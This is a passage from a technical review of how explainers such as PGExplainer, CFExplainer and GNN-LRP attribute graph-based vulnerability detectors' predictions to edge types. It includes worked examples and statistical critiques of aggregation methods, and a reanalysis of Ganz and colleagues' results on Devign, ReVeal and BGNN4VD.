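A lower temperature $\tau$ pushes the edge weight closer to 0 or 1. For example, if the score is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the weight is about 0.40 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. The model then classifies the sampled graph. Training adjusts $\Psi$ to bring this prediction close to its prediction on the original graph, with size and entropy penalties like those of GNNExplainer. Once trained, PGExplainer can score a new graph without further optimisation, and Luo and colleagues found that it ran up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer.

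The formula does not include the edge's type. Both edges from the comparison to the call have the same $z_i$ and $z_j$, so PGExplainer must give them the same score, even when the model is typed and relies on only one of them. PGExplainer can give different scores to an edge and the reversed copy that BGNN4VD adds, because reversing the edge swaps the two vectors.

PGExplainer can still produce very different averages for syntax and data flow, because the two types usually connect different nodes. In `f`, no data-flow edge connects the same two nodes as a syntax edge. The syntax edge from the comparison to the literal `8` may score low and the data-flow edge from the parameter `n` to the call may score high, but only because of the nodes they connect. A high data-flow share from PGExplainer could mean that the model uses data flow, or that data-flow edges tend to connect nodes that matter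 for other reasons.

Deep networks can make the scores even less informative. After many rounds of message passing, node vectors tend to become similar, and if they became identical, PGExplainer would give every edge in the graph the same score. In their best runs, Ganz and colleagues measured an average distance between node vectors of 1.0 for ReVeal, 0.88 for BGNN4VD and only 0.21 for their rebuilt Devign.

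A trained explainer can avoid this limit by scoring messages instead of pairs of nodes. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) presents GraphMask, which learns a gate for every message, using parameters shared across the training data. In a typed network, parallel edges send different messages, so a gate that depends on the message can score them differently. The paper uses GraphMask to find which edge types two language-processing models rely on, and leaves applications in other fields to future work.

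### CFExplainer

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to program graphs in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*. Their method, CFExplainer, looks for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes a detector's label from vulnerable to non-vulnerable.

One example is a buffer overflow in the video software FFmpeg, CVE-2016-10190. The program reads a chunk size from a web server's reply without rejecting negative numbers. Deleting the data-flow edge from the statement that reads the chunk size to the one that computes the size of a later write is enough to change the label, so the explanation directs a developer to the unchecked value.

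CFExplainer learns a mask $\hat{M}$, as GNNExplainer does, but with the opposite aim:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,P(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{A}, X) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{BCE}(\tilde{A}, A), \qquad \tilde{A} = A \odot \sigma(\hat{M})$$

The first term falls as the original label becomes less likely. The second, a binary cross-entropy, rises as the masked graph $\tilde{A}$ moves away from the original $A$. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two. After 800 rounds, the method removes the eight edges with the lowest mask values. Eight is preset, so this set needn't be the smallest that works. An exhaustive search then tries all 255 combinations of these eight edges and keeps those whose removal changes the label. The search can't find a smaller solution that includes an edge outside these eight.

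The two aims lead to different results for redundant edges. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction, GNNExplainer can keep one and drop the other, whereas CFExplainer has to remove both.

Chu and colleagues tested CFExplainer on Big-Vul, the dataset also used for DeepDFA, after balancing the two classes. They trained four two-layer detectors on program dependence graphs, each with a different kind of graph layer. The detectors' accuracy was about 71 to 72 per cent, and their F1 scores were between 51 and 56. They then compared CFExplainer with six other explainers on the vulnerable functions each detector had found. An explanation counted as accurate if it included code that the developers deleted or modified in the repair. An explanation's F1 score was also lower if it included other statements or missed changed ones.

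| Detector | Accuracy, CFExplainer | Accuracy, best rival | F1, CFExplainer | F1, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 61.23 | 59.06 (GNNExplainer) | 17.84 | 17.29 (GNNExplainer) |
| GGNN | 61.25 | 61.25 (GNNExplainer) | 18.48 | 18.76 (GNNExplainer) |
| GIN | 60.12 | 54.94 (GNN-LRP) | 18.03 | 17.54 (GNN-LRP) |
| GraphConv | 53.75 | 53.12 (GNNExplainer) | 16.32 | 16.31 (GNNExplainer) |

Chu and colleagues report average accuracy gains of 12 to 28 per cent for CFExplainer, but these are measured against the mean of all six rival methods, some of them weak. CFExplainer clearly beats the best rival only on the GIN detector. Chu and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ separately for each detector but ran the rivals with settings from earlier work, which may account for some of the difference.

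The comparison has no random baseline, so its scores are hard to interpret. Eight edges can touch up to 16 statements, which gives an explanation many chances to include a changed line. CFExplainer's precision was between 12.77 and 14.36 per cent, so only about one in seven of the statements it marked had changed in the repair.

These figures measure task alignment. To measure faithfulness, Chu and colleagues removed each explanation from the graph and counted how often the label changed, a rate they call the probability of necessity. CFExplainer had the highest rate for all four detectors, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of the seven methods designed to change the label.

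CFExplainer can't separate parallel edges because it represents the graph and the mask as single matrices, each with one entry per ordered pair of nodes. In the `while` loop above, removing the entry for the condition and the body deletes both the data dependence and the control dependence. If the label changes, the explanation doesn't show which dependence mattered.

### GNN-LRP

The methods described so far score each edge separately, but an edge often matters only in combination with others. In `f`, the data-flow edge from the parameter `n` to the comparison shows what the program checks, and the edge from the comparison to the call shows what the check protects. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) score such combinations directly in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*. Their method, GNN-LRP, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a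 prediction backwards through a neural network.

A walk is a sequence of nodes with one node for the input and one for each layer, so it follows a possible route of information through the network. In a two-layer network, the route from `n` through the comparison to the call is one walk. GNN-LRP starts with the output, treats it as a quantity of relevance, and divides it among the nodes of the last layer. It then divides each node's relevance among the nodes that sent it messages, in proportion to what they contributed. For a simple graph convolution, the rule is

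$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J}\sum_{j \in J} \lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}\; R_{kL\ldots}$$

Here $J$, $K$ and $L$ are nodes in successive layers, and $j$ and $k$ are neurons, the individual numbers in the vectors of $J$ and $K$. The connection between $J$ and $K$ has strength $\lambda_{JK}$, and neuron $j$ has value $h_j$. The weight between $j$ and $k$ is $w^{\wedge}_{jk}$, with positive weights enlarged to reduce noise.

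Suppose the call to `memcpy` has a relevance of 0.9, and the comparison contributed twice as much to it as the parameter `src`. The comparison then gets 0.6 and `src` gets 0.3. One layer further back, suppose the comparison's 0.6 divides into 0.4 for `n` and 0.2 for the declaration of `buf`, while all of the 0.3 for `src` goes to the function node. The result is three walks:

| Walk | Relevance |
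|---|---|
| `n` to comparison to call | 0.4 |
| declaration to comparison to call | 0.2 |
| function to `src` to call | 0.3 |

Schnake and colleagues note that users can reassign relevance from walks to edges. A simple way is to divide each walk's relevance equally among its edges. The data-flow edge from `n` to the comparison then gets 0.2, the control-flow edge from the declaration gets 0.1, and the syntax edge and the data-flow edge on the third walk get 0.15 each. The edge from the comparison to the call is part of two walks and gets 0.3, so the edge scores still sum to 0.9.

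This conversion loses information. The edge scores no longer show that the network combined the check on `n` with the call. Relevance can also be negative, so an edge that supports the label on one walk and opposes it on another may end up with a score near zero. Networks often also pass a node's old vector back to the node itself, and the relevance of that step belongs to no edge type.

The 0.3 for the step from the comparison to the call also has no clear type, because two edges join these nodes and a walk lists only nodes. The published method therefore fails the test of parallel edges, but a small extension might pass it. Schnake and colleagues give a rule for spectral networks, which use several connection matrices, each with its own weights. A typed layer has the same form, with one matrix per edge type. The rule adds up the contributions of all the matrices before it assigns relevance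 to a pair of nodes. Keeping these contributions separate would give each type its own share of the relevance.

Gated layers are another obstacle to using GNN-LRP. The GNN-LRP paper gives rules for three kinds of network, none of them gated, but the original Devign, ReVeal and BGNN4VD all use gated layers. Anyone who applies the method to these detectors has to choose an extra rule for the gates, and the scores may depend on that choice.

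The number of walks is also a practical problem, because GNN-LRP needs a separate backward pass for each one. With its entry and exit markers, `f` has 16 nodes, so an eight-layer network allows about 69 billion sequences of nine nodes, although most of them don't follow edges. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023) presents two algorithms that find the most relevant walks in polynomial instead of exponential time, an exact one for walks between individual neurons and an approximate one for walks between nodes. However, the top walks aren't enough to calculate edge-type totals if the many weaker walks together hold much of the relevance. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2022) gives a method for adding up the relevance of all walks within a chosen part of the graph.

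### Gradient methods

A gradient measures how much the prediction would change if one input number changed slightly. When the inputs are node features, the result is a score for each node. Ganz and colleagues tested several versions. The plain gradient is noisy, so SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input, 50 of them in their study. Another version multiplies the gradient by the input value. Integrated gradients follow the features from a neutral baseline $x'$ to their actual values $x$ and average the gradient along the way:

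$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

$F$ is the model's output for the label, and $i$ is one feature of one node. Ganz and colleagues used a baseline in which every node feature is zero. The edges stay in place throughout, so the method measures what the nodes' contents contribute.

Gradients can also score edges directly. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues compare their methods with a baseline that takes the gradient with respect to the matrix of edges. If a typed network has a separate matrix for each edge type, edges of different types between the same two nodes get separate gradients. Ying and colleagues caution that such gradients can be misleading, because an edge is either present or absent, while the gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change in its value.

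Ganz and colleagues used the node versions and derived each edge's score from the scores of its two endpoints. They did the same for GNN-LRP, so ten of their twelve explainers had to give parallel edges the same score. PGExplainer's formula has the same effect. Only GNNExplainer might have scored parallel edges separately, and it may not have, because Ganz and colleagues define a graph's edges as a set of node pairs, in which each pair can occur only once.

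## Adding up edge scores by edge type

An analyst who wants to know how much a detector relied on data flow has to combine hundreds of edge scores into one total per edge type. Ganz and colleagues did this for their three rebuilt detectors by scoring every edge and then counting the highest-scoring edges of each type.

### From node scores to edge scores

For the ten explainers that didn't score edges directly, Ganz and colleagues computed an edge's score as the harmonic mean of the scores $a$ and $b$ of its two nodes:

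$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Ganz and colleagues wanted an edge to count as important only if both its nodes are similarly important, so they used the harmonic mean of the two node scores. Node scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give an edge score of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. An edge between two nodes that both score 0.4 ranks above the 0.9 and 0.1 edge under the harmonic mean but below it under the ordinary average.

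The formula doesn't use an edge's type or direction, so edges between the same two nodes get the same score, like the two from the comparison to the call in `f`. In graphs that also record data flow inside a statement, a syntax edge can tie with a data-flow edge. For `len = n + 1;`, a syntax edge links the assignment to the sum, and a data-flow edge links the sum back to the assignment, which receives its value. These two edges always get the same score, even if the network learned to ignore one of them.

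The conversion can also give a high score to an edge that the model didn't use. In the GNN-LRP example with three walks through `f`, if each node gets the total relevance of the walks that pass through it, the call gets 0.9, the comparison 0.6 and the parameter `n` 0.4. The data-flow edge from `n` to the call then gets a harmonic mean of 0.55, although none of the three walks follows it. The data-flow edge from `n` to the comparison, which carried a relevance of 0.4, gets only 0.48. The converted scores show where the marked nodes lie in the graph, but they are weak evidence of which edges carried the information.

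This matters most for nodes that collect relevance for other reasons. Ganz and colleagues noticed that the explainers that distinguished least between vulnerable and safe code put most of their relevance on the root node. Yet removing the root nodes lowered accuracy by only 8 per cent for BGNN4VD and 5 per cent for ReVeal, and left it unchanged for Devign, so they suspect that the focus on the roots comes from the explainers rather than the models. In `f`, all four edges at the function node are syntax edges, so an inflated root score raises the syntax count whenever the root's neighbours also score highly.

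### Counting the highest-scoring edges

Ganz and colleagues next took the top 10 per cent of edges and counted them by type. That is about 113 edges for ReVeal's median graph and two for `f`. With the node scores above, these two are the parallel edges from the comparison to the call, which score 0.72 each. The histogram would show half control flow and half control dependence, whichever of the two relations the model used.

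A larger invented graph, with 100 edges, shows a different problem. The table lists how many edges of each type are in the top ten.

| Edge type | Edges in the graph | Edges in the top ten | Share of the top ten | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 70 | 5 | 50% | 0.71 |
| Control flow | 15 | 1 | 10% | 0.67 |
| Data flow | 15 | 4 | 40% | 2.67 |

By raw share, syntax comes first. But syntax edges make up 70 per cent of the graph, so ten edges drawn at random would include about seven of them. Enrichment corrects for this by dividing a type's share of the top edges by its share of all edges:

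$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{k/n}{K/N}$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ top edges belong to the type, as do $K$ of all $N$ edges. For data flow, enrichment is 0.40 divided by 0.15, or 2.67. The highlighted edges include more syntax edges than data-flow edges, but a data-flow edge was nearly four times as likely as a syntax edge to be highlighted, so enrichment is the better guide to which edge types the explainer tends to highlight.

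Enrichment is also distorted, because rare edge types can reach much higher values than common ones. Even if all ten top edges were syntax edges, the enrichment for syntax would be only 1.43, while data flow could reach 6.67.

The result also depends on which edges the graph's designer includes. *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (Haque, Ali and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector, ExplainVulD, that keeps 13 edge types and discards the rest. Among the 13 are dominance edges, which record that every path to one statement passes through another. Suppose someone added 100 dominance edges to the example and the top ten edges stayed the same. Data flow would fall from 15 to 7.5 per cent of the graph, and its enrichment would double to 5.33.

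Ganz and colleagues plot raw shares, but their histograms allow a rough correction because they include a baseline that gives every node a random score. Every edge then has about the same chance of scoring highly, so the baseline's bars should be close to each edge type's share of all edges. Dividing an explainer's bar by the baseline's bar gives an approximate enrichment.

### Testing the count against chance

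Four data-flow edges in a top ten could be luck. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible count when someone draws ten edges at random without putting any back. Biologists use it to check whether a list of genes contains surprisingly many with the same function, a method that *Dissecting complex transcriptional responses using pathway-level scores based on prior information* sets out. *Explainable Enrichment-Driven GrAph Reasoner (EDGAR) for Large Knowledge Graphs* (2024) applies the same test to a graph of drugs, genes and diseases. For the example here, the probability of four or more data-flow edges is

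$$P(X \ge 4) = \sum_{k=4}^{10} \frac{\binom{15}{k}\binom{85}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.041$$

The expected number of data-flow edges is 1.5, and four or more would turn up by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The shortage of syntax edges is less striking, since five or fewer would turn up about 14 per cent of the time. An analyst who tests all three edge types should also use a stricter threshold. Dividing the usual 5 per cent by three gives 1.7 per cent, which the data-flow result does not meet.

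The bigger problem is that the test treats edge scores as independent. Edges in one graph share nodes, so their scores are correlated. For example, under the harmonic mean, a higher score for the `memcpy` node raises the score of every edge into it whose other node also has a positive score.

In ExplainVulD, Haque and colleagues list the five highest-scoring edges for a Chrome function that converts text between encodings. Three are data-flow edges, and all three start at the same statement, `state = 8`. The other two both start at one assignment. The three data-flow edges may therefore amount to a single observation about one statement rather than evidence of a strong preference for data flow.

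An extreme version of the 100-edge graph shows how much this can matter. Suppose the edges come in 20 bundles of five, and the edges in a bundle always have the same type and the same score. There are 14 syntax bundles, three control-flow bundles and three data-flow bundles, so each type has as many edges as before. The top ten then consists of two whole bundles. By chance alone, it includes at least one data-flow bundle, and therefore at least five data-flow edges, 28 per cent of the time. With independent edges, it would include five or more data-flow edges only 0.6 per cent of the time.

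In *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010) measured the damage this assumption does in genetics. They randomly shuffled the sample labels in 202 gene-activity datasets, which removed any real link between genes and conditions. They then ran a standard test that assumes genes are independent, with a threshold meant to produce a false finding in at most 5 per cent of shuffles. False findings often appeared in more than half of the shuffles. The variance of the test statistic grows with $(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of genes in a set and $\rho$ is their average correlation, so even a weak correlation distorts the test when the set is large. Program graphs can have hundreds of syntax edges, so they likely have the same problem, although its size in code models has to be measured separately.

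Gatti and colleagues fixed the false findings by comparing the real result with results from shuffled samples, which keep the correlations between genes. A rough equivalent for code is to shuffle the node scores within each graph, recompute the edge scores and see how often data flow scores as high as it did before shuffling. This preserves the shared nodes but not the tendency of neighbouring nodes to have similar scores, so the test will still be somewhat too lenient. For a claim about many functions, an analyst can instead resample whole functions and see how much the average enrichment varies. Such corrections can reduce sensitivity. In *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias*, a method that adjusts for correlation removed the false findings in all seven datasets but missed a real one in two.

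### Choices that change the totals

An analyst can reach different conclusions from the same edge scores by adding them up differently. In the 100-edge example, suppose each of the four top data-flow edges scores 0.9, the control-flow edge 0.6 and each of the five syntax edges 0.5. The other 90 edges score 0.1 each.

| Method | Syntax | Control flow | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, top ten | 50% | 10% | 40% |
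| Summed score, top ten | 37% | 9% | 54% |
| Summed score, all edges | 57% | 13% | 30% |

Data flow has the highest total only when the analyst sums just the ten highest-scoring edges. Across the whole graph, 65 weak syntax edges have a higher total score than four strong data-flow edges. The weak scores may be noise or real influence, depending on the explainer. They can be real because, as *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* points out, many weakly relevant routes between neurons may sum to a strongly relevant route between nodes.

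Some networks spread an edge type's influence over its edges. *Controllable Edge-Type-Specific Interpretation in Multi-Relational Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2024) explains a network that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs. The network gives each edge type its own weight matrix and its own divisor, which can be the number of neighbours of that type. If a node has four incoming data-flow edges and one control-flow edge, each data-flow message is then divided by four and the control-flow message by one. Counting the top-scoring edges would favour control flow even if both types contributed equally in total.

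When edge scores can be negative, the total for each edge type depends on whether signed or absolute scores are added. Occlusion, a simple explainer described in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025), removes an edge and records the change in the output, which can be positive or negative. For the label "vulnerable", the edges around a bounds check may well have negative scores, because the check is evidence of safety. Suppose four data-flow edges score 0.9, 0.8, −0.8 and −0.7, and five syntax edges score 0.2 each. The signed totals are 0.2 for data flow and 1.0 for syntax, but the absolute totals are 3.2 and 1.0. Absolute scores are better for measuring what the model relied on, and signed scores for measuring what pushed it towards the label. GNNExplainer's mask values run from 0 to 1, so they can't show that an edge counted against the label.

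The harmonic mean also doesn't work with negative scores. Node scores of 0.5 and −0.4 give an edge score of −4, and scores of 0.5 and −0.5 make the formula divide by zero. An analyst has to take absolute values or drop the negative scores before converting node scores to edge scores.

The cutoff can change the answer just as much. Suppose the first five edges in the ranking include all four data-flow edges, and none of the edges in places 11 to 20 is a data-flow edge. Data flow's enrichment is then 5.33 for the top five, 2.67 for the top ten and 1.33 for the top 20. Reporting several cutoffs would show this and takes almost no extra work. Ties make the exact cutoff arbitrary too. If it falls between two tied parallel edges, the one included may be whichever the software stored first.

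Because functions differ greatly in size, averaging each function's share can give a very different result from pooling all the top edges. For example, one function might have 1,000 edges, with ten data-flow edges in its top 100, and another might have 50 edges, with four data-flow edges in its top five. The average share is 45 per cent, but the pooled share is 14 out of 105, or 13 per cent. The average is better for claims about the typical function, because the pooled share mostly describes the largest functions.

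Comparing vulnerable with safe code seems to avoid some of these problems, because any explainer bias that affects both groups equally should cancel out. Ganz and colleagues plot the two groups separately, and for BGNN4VD they report that SmoothGrad's histogram was the same in both. But the groups may contain different code. For example, data-flow edges might make up 40 per cent of the top edges in vulnerable functions and 20 per cent in safe ones. If they also make up 20 per cent of all edges in the vulnerable functions and 10 per cent in the safe ones, enrichment is 2 in both groups and the gap disappears. The ReVeal dataset counts both repaired functions and untouched functions from the same files as safe, and the untouched ones may differ from the vulnerable ones in many ways. Comparing each vulnerable function with its own repaired version is a fairer test.

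Some explainers build a preference for certain edge types into the scores. Li and colleagues' CETExplainer adds a bonus for each edge type, with weights that the user sets in advance to favour biologically meaningful edges. This may make the explanations more useful to a biologist, but the total for each edge type then partly reflects the user's weights.

ExplainVulD does something similar less openly. Each edge's score is the average of the output's sensitivity to that edge and the length of the vector that the network learned for the edge's type. This length is the same for every edge of that type in every function. Suppose it is 1.2 for data flow and 0.8 for syntax. A data-flow edge with a sensitivity of 0.1 then scores 0.65, while a syntax edge with a sensitivity of 0.3 scores only 0.55. Haque and colleagues call the length a heuristic for structural importance, but a long vector may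 not have a large effect on the prediction, because the network multiplies it by further weights.

### Type shares in untyped networks

An untyped network doesn't receive edge types, so a high data-flow share can't mean that it used data flow as a distinct relation. Swapping the labels "syntax" and "data flow" on every edge would swap the two shares without changing the network's input or prediction.

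The share can still be informative if the explainer scores edges well. A high data-flow share then means that the important messages travelled along edges that a program-analysis tool would label as data flow. The model might do worse without those edges, but that would also be true if they were useful only as shortcuts between distant nodes. Ganz and colleagues' rebuilt Devign is a network of this kind, so its histogram shows where the important code is and can't show a learned preference for a relation.

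An edge type's share of the total score can mean more in a typed network. *FusionVul* (2026), for example, describes a detector whose gated network has separate matrices for syntax, control-flow and data-dependence edges. Even then, the explainer has to score parallel edges separately, which a harmonic mean of node scores can't do. Typed layers also don't guarantee that the types matter much. Luo, Xu and Xu (2025) argue in *Detecting Code Vulnerabilities with Heterogeneous GNN Training* that edges in typed gated networks mainly pass node information along and may not capture what is distinctive about each type.

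### Paths that mix types

Adding up scores by type also assumes that each piece of relevance belongs to one type. In `f`, the walk from `n` through the comparison to the call starts with a data-flow edge and ends with a control-flow or control-dependence edge. Schnake and colleagues show why the relevance of such a walk is hard to divide between its edges. A graph network's layers multiply the strengths of the edges along a walk, so the walk's contribution depends on all of them jointly and would be zero if any edge had a strength of zero.

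Suppose the walk has a relevance of 0.4, and its first step is a data-flow edge and its second a control-flow edge. Equal division gives 0.2 to each type. Assigning the walk to its first edge gives all 0.4 to data flow, and assigning it to its last edge gives all 0.4 to control flow. Nothing in the model's arithmetic makes one of these rules more correct than the others. Shapley values also divide joint effects between types, but by a more principled rule, which averages each type's effect over every order of adding the types.

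The alternative is to keep mixed walks in separate categories, such as "data flow, then control flow". For a bounds check, that category is closer to what an engineer wants to know than either type alone. But the categories soon become too numerous to manage, because four edge types in an eight-layer network allow 65,536 sequences. An analyst could group the walks by the set of edge types they contain, which leaves only 15 categories but loses the order of the types.

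Yao and Zhao (2026), in *RACE*, reject adding up edge scores. They argue that a scattered set of important edges can't show which relation drives a prediction, so their method deletes whole relations and checks whether the prediction changes. One of their test graphs links research papers that share authors or keywords, and the network predicts where each paper was published. For about 82 per cent of the correctly classified papers, the prediction stayed the same even when both relations were deleted. For those papers, a histogram of top edges would still have shown shares for the two relations that add up to 100 per cent.

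The relations also interacted. Deleting one or both changed the prediction for 18 per cent of the papers, but deleting both changed it for only 14 per cent. For some papers, then, deleting one relation changed the prediction and deleting the other as well changed it back, which a fixed share per edge type cannot describe.

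## What edge-type attributions showed for three vulnerability detectors

Ganz and colleagues applied twelve explainers to three vulnerability detectors and compared the edge types each one marked. The best explainer for BGNN4VD gave high scores only to syntax edges, while a weaker one marked more data flow. Ganz and colleagues took such results as a hint that the detectors had learned accidental patterns in their training data. But the explainers could also be inaccurate, or syntax could be useful for finding bugs.

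### The detectors and their data

Ganz and colleagues rebuilt the detectors and ran each one ten times, using a different split of training and test data each time. The table shows the average results as percentages.

| Detector | Code | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU | 55.7 | 55.3 | 90.3 | 68.6 |
| ReVeal | C and C++ functions from Chromium and Debian | 84.7 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
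| BGNN4VD | Java files from projects such as Tomcat and Struts | 88.1 | 84.1 | 90.1 | 87.0 |

The rebuilt Devign had learned very little. Its F1 score was only two points higher than the 66.7 a model would get by labelling every function vulnerable, since the dataset contains 6,000 vulnerable and 6,000 safe functions.

ReVeal's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. Its precision and recall imply that about 18 per cent of the test functions were vulnerable, so a model that labelled every function safe would be right about 82 per cent of the time.

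BGNN4VD is the most convincing of the three. Its dataset, Vulas, has 1,000 vulnerable samples, 500 repaired ones and 500 random files from the same projects. A model that recognised only the random files would reach 75 per cent accuracy. BGNN4VD reached 88 per cent, so it must also have distinguished many repaired files from vulnerable ones.

### The explainers and the six criteria

Three of the explainers, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GNN-LRP, were designed for graph networks. The other nine are general methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, gradient times input, and ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation. Class activation mapping (CAM) scores a node by its features in the last hidden layer, weighted by their connection to the output. GradCAM does something similar with gradients. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients, and excitation backpropagation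 follows only positive weights. Ganz and colleagues used random node scores as a baseline.

They compared the methods on six criteria. The closest to faithfulness is descriptive accuracy:

$$DA_k = \mathrm{acc}(f, D) - \mathrm{acc}(f, D_{-k})$$

Here $f$ is the detector, $D$ is the test set, and $D_{-k}$ is the same set with the highest-scoring $k$ per cent of nodes removed from every graph. If accuracy falls from 88 to 60 per cent, the descriptive accuracy is 28 points. Ganz and colleagues tried seven values of $k$ from 1 to 75 and summarised each explainer's results by the area under the resulting curve. Because Devign's accuracy was already so low, they measured its fall in F1 instead.

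Contrastivity measures whether an explainer marks different kinds of node in vulnerable and safe code. Ganz and colleagues took the top 10 per cent of nodes, counted their types and compared the two groups:

$$\chi^2(x, y) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i - y_i)^2}{x_i + y_i}$$

The share of node type $i$ is $x_i$ in one group and $y_i$ in the other. For example, if the top nodes are 50 per cent calls, 30 per cent variables and 20 per cent literals in vulnerable code, and 30, 30 and 40 per cent in safe code, the contrastivity is about 0.06. Groups with identical shares score 0, and groups with no types in common score 1.

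The remaining criteria are structural robustness (how many of the top nodes stay the same when random edges are removed), sparsity (how many scores are close to zero), stability across repeated runs, and running time.

High contrastivity is hard to interpret, because random scores beat all twelve explainers on Devign and ReVeal. On ReVeal, random scores reached 0.40, while the best explainer, GNN-LRP, reached 0.35. Random scores contain no information about the model, so the 0.40 must come from differences between the two groups of code or from chance differences in rare node types.

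### Descriptive accuracy

The table shows the area under the descriptive accuracy curve for the random baseline and the seven explainers for which Ganz and colleagues plotted edge types.

| Explainer | Devign | ReVeal | BGNN4VD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| GradCAM | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
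| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

No explainer is reliable across all three detectors. SmoothGrad is the best on BGNN4VD but does worse than random on ReVeal, even though Ganz and colleagues tuned its settings for ReVeal. Random scores beat every explainer except CAM on ReVeal, including the five not in the table, but CAM does worse than random on BGNN4VD.

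PGExplainer scored 0.22 on BGNN4VD, only slightly above the random score of 0.19, and both scores varied by about 0.01 between runs. Its edge-type totals are therefore weak evidence about what the model used, even if they look sensible.

Correctly flagged functions make up only about 11 per cent of ReVeal's test set, so any fall in accuracy greater than that must come partly from safe functions that the model starts to flag once their nodes are missing. CAM's 0.29 in the ReVeal column may therefore reflect what keeps safe functions from being flagged as much as why the model flags vulnerable ones.

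### The edge types that the explainers marked

On BGNN4VD, SmoothGrad gave high relevance only to syntax edges, and its histogram was the same for vulnerable and safe code. PGExplainer gave much more relevance to the edge types that Ganz and colleagues consider meaningful. They concluded from the differences between the histograms for vulnerable and safe code that data flow seems important for finding vulnerabilities in this dataset.

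On ReVeal, most general methods assigned little relevance to the meaningful edge types. Only GNNExplainer and PGExplainer assigned them more relevance when the code was vulnerable. Control flow seemed unimportant in vulnerable functions. On Devign, the general methods assigned most of their relevance to syntax edges and edges between consecutive tokens. The rebuilt Devign doesn't distinguish edge types, so this pattern can't come from a learned preference for those types.

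GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are also the only methods whose edge scores weren't harmonic means of node scores. That difference alone could explain why they stood out on ReVeal. Like them, GNN-LRP was designed for graphs, but its edge scores were converted from node scores, and Ganz and colleagues don't list it among the methods that marked more meaningful edges in vulnerable functions.

We can't use descriptive accuracy to tell which histogram is right, because the reported scores come from removing nodes. SmoothGrad's score of 0.34 shows that the nodes it marked mattered to BGNN4VD, but not that the syntax edges between them did.

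Ganz and colleagues give an example from Openfire, a chat server with a bug (CVE-2019-18394) that let an attacker choose an address from which the server would fetch an image. BGNN4VD correctly flagged the code. Ganz and colleagues took SmoothGrad's top 10 per cent of nodes and followed the control-flow and data-flow edges between them. The path led from the incoming request to the host name, then to the call that fetches the image, and finally to an `if` statement where they would expect the program to check its input. SmoothGrad had therefore marked the nodes involved in a data-flow bug, even though its histogram showed only syntax edges.

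SmoothGrad had the highest contrastivity on BGNN4VD, 0.30, so it marked different types of node in vulnerable and safe code. The two groups looked the same in the histogram because it counted only edge types.

Ganz and colleagues also didn't report enrichment, so a histogram dominated by syntax may simply reflect how many syntax edges the graphs contain.

### The root-node check

The explainers with very low contrastivity assigned most of the relevance to root nodes. When Ganz and colleagues removed these nodes, accuracy fell by only 8 per cent for BGNN4VD, 5 per cent for ReVeal and 0 per cent for Devign. They took this as a hint that the explainers focus on the roots but the models do not.

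The check is less conclusive than it seems. Devign was barely better than guessing, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. ReVeal beats a model that labels everything safe by about three points, and it lost more than that. Its median graph has 333 nodes, so a 5 per cent loss is large if each function has a single root. BGNN4VD's loss of 8 points is about a fifth of its lead over random guessing.

A small loss also doesn't prove the explainers were wrong. After eight rounds of message passing, the root's vector contains information from much of the function, and other nodes' vectors may contain the same information. The model could then rely heavily on the root when it is present but perform almost as well without it.

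### Did the detectors learn artefacts?

Many explainers gave high relevance to nodes and edges that Ganz and colleagues considered unimportant, even when descriptive accuracy was high. The researchers suggest that the detectors learned artefacts, which are patterns that correlate with the label in one dataset but are unrelated to the bug. Several explainers produced the same result, so they argue that it comes from how the networks learn.

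The explainers' agreement is weak support for this, because ten of them converted nodes to edges in the same way, and all of them worked on graphs that probably contain mostly syntax edges. In the root-node check, the models kept most of their accuracy without the roots, which is evidence against one possible artefact. The check can't rule out artefacts elsewhere, such as in variable names.

Tests that rewrite the code give better evidence. In his doctoral thesis, *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning*, Ganz (2023) reports that ReVeal's balanced accuracy, which gives vulnerable and safe code equal weight, fell by about 20 per cent when code got a new layout, new names or obfuscation that preserved its meaning. A detector that used only the cause of each bug should not have lost any accuracy. ReVeal therefore probably learned some artefacts, but the test doesn't show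 whether they involved syntax edges. Obfuscation also added statements and function definitions, so the rewrites changed more than the syntax tree.

### Did the explainers misplace the relevance?

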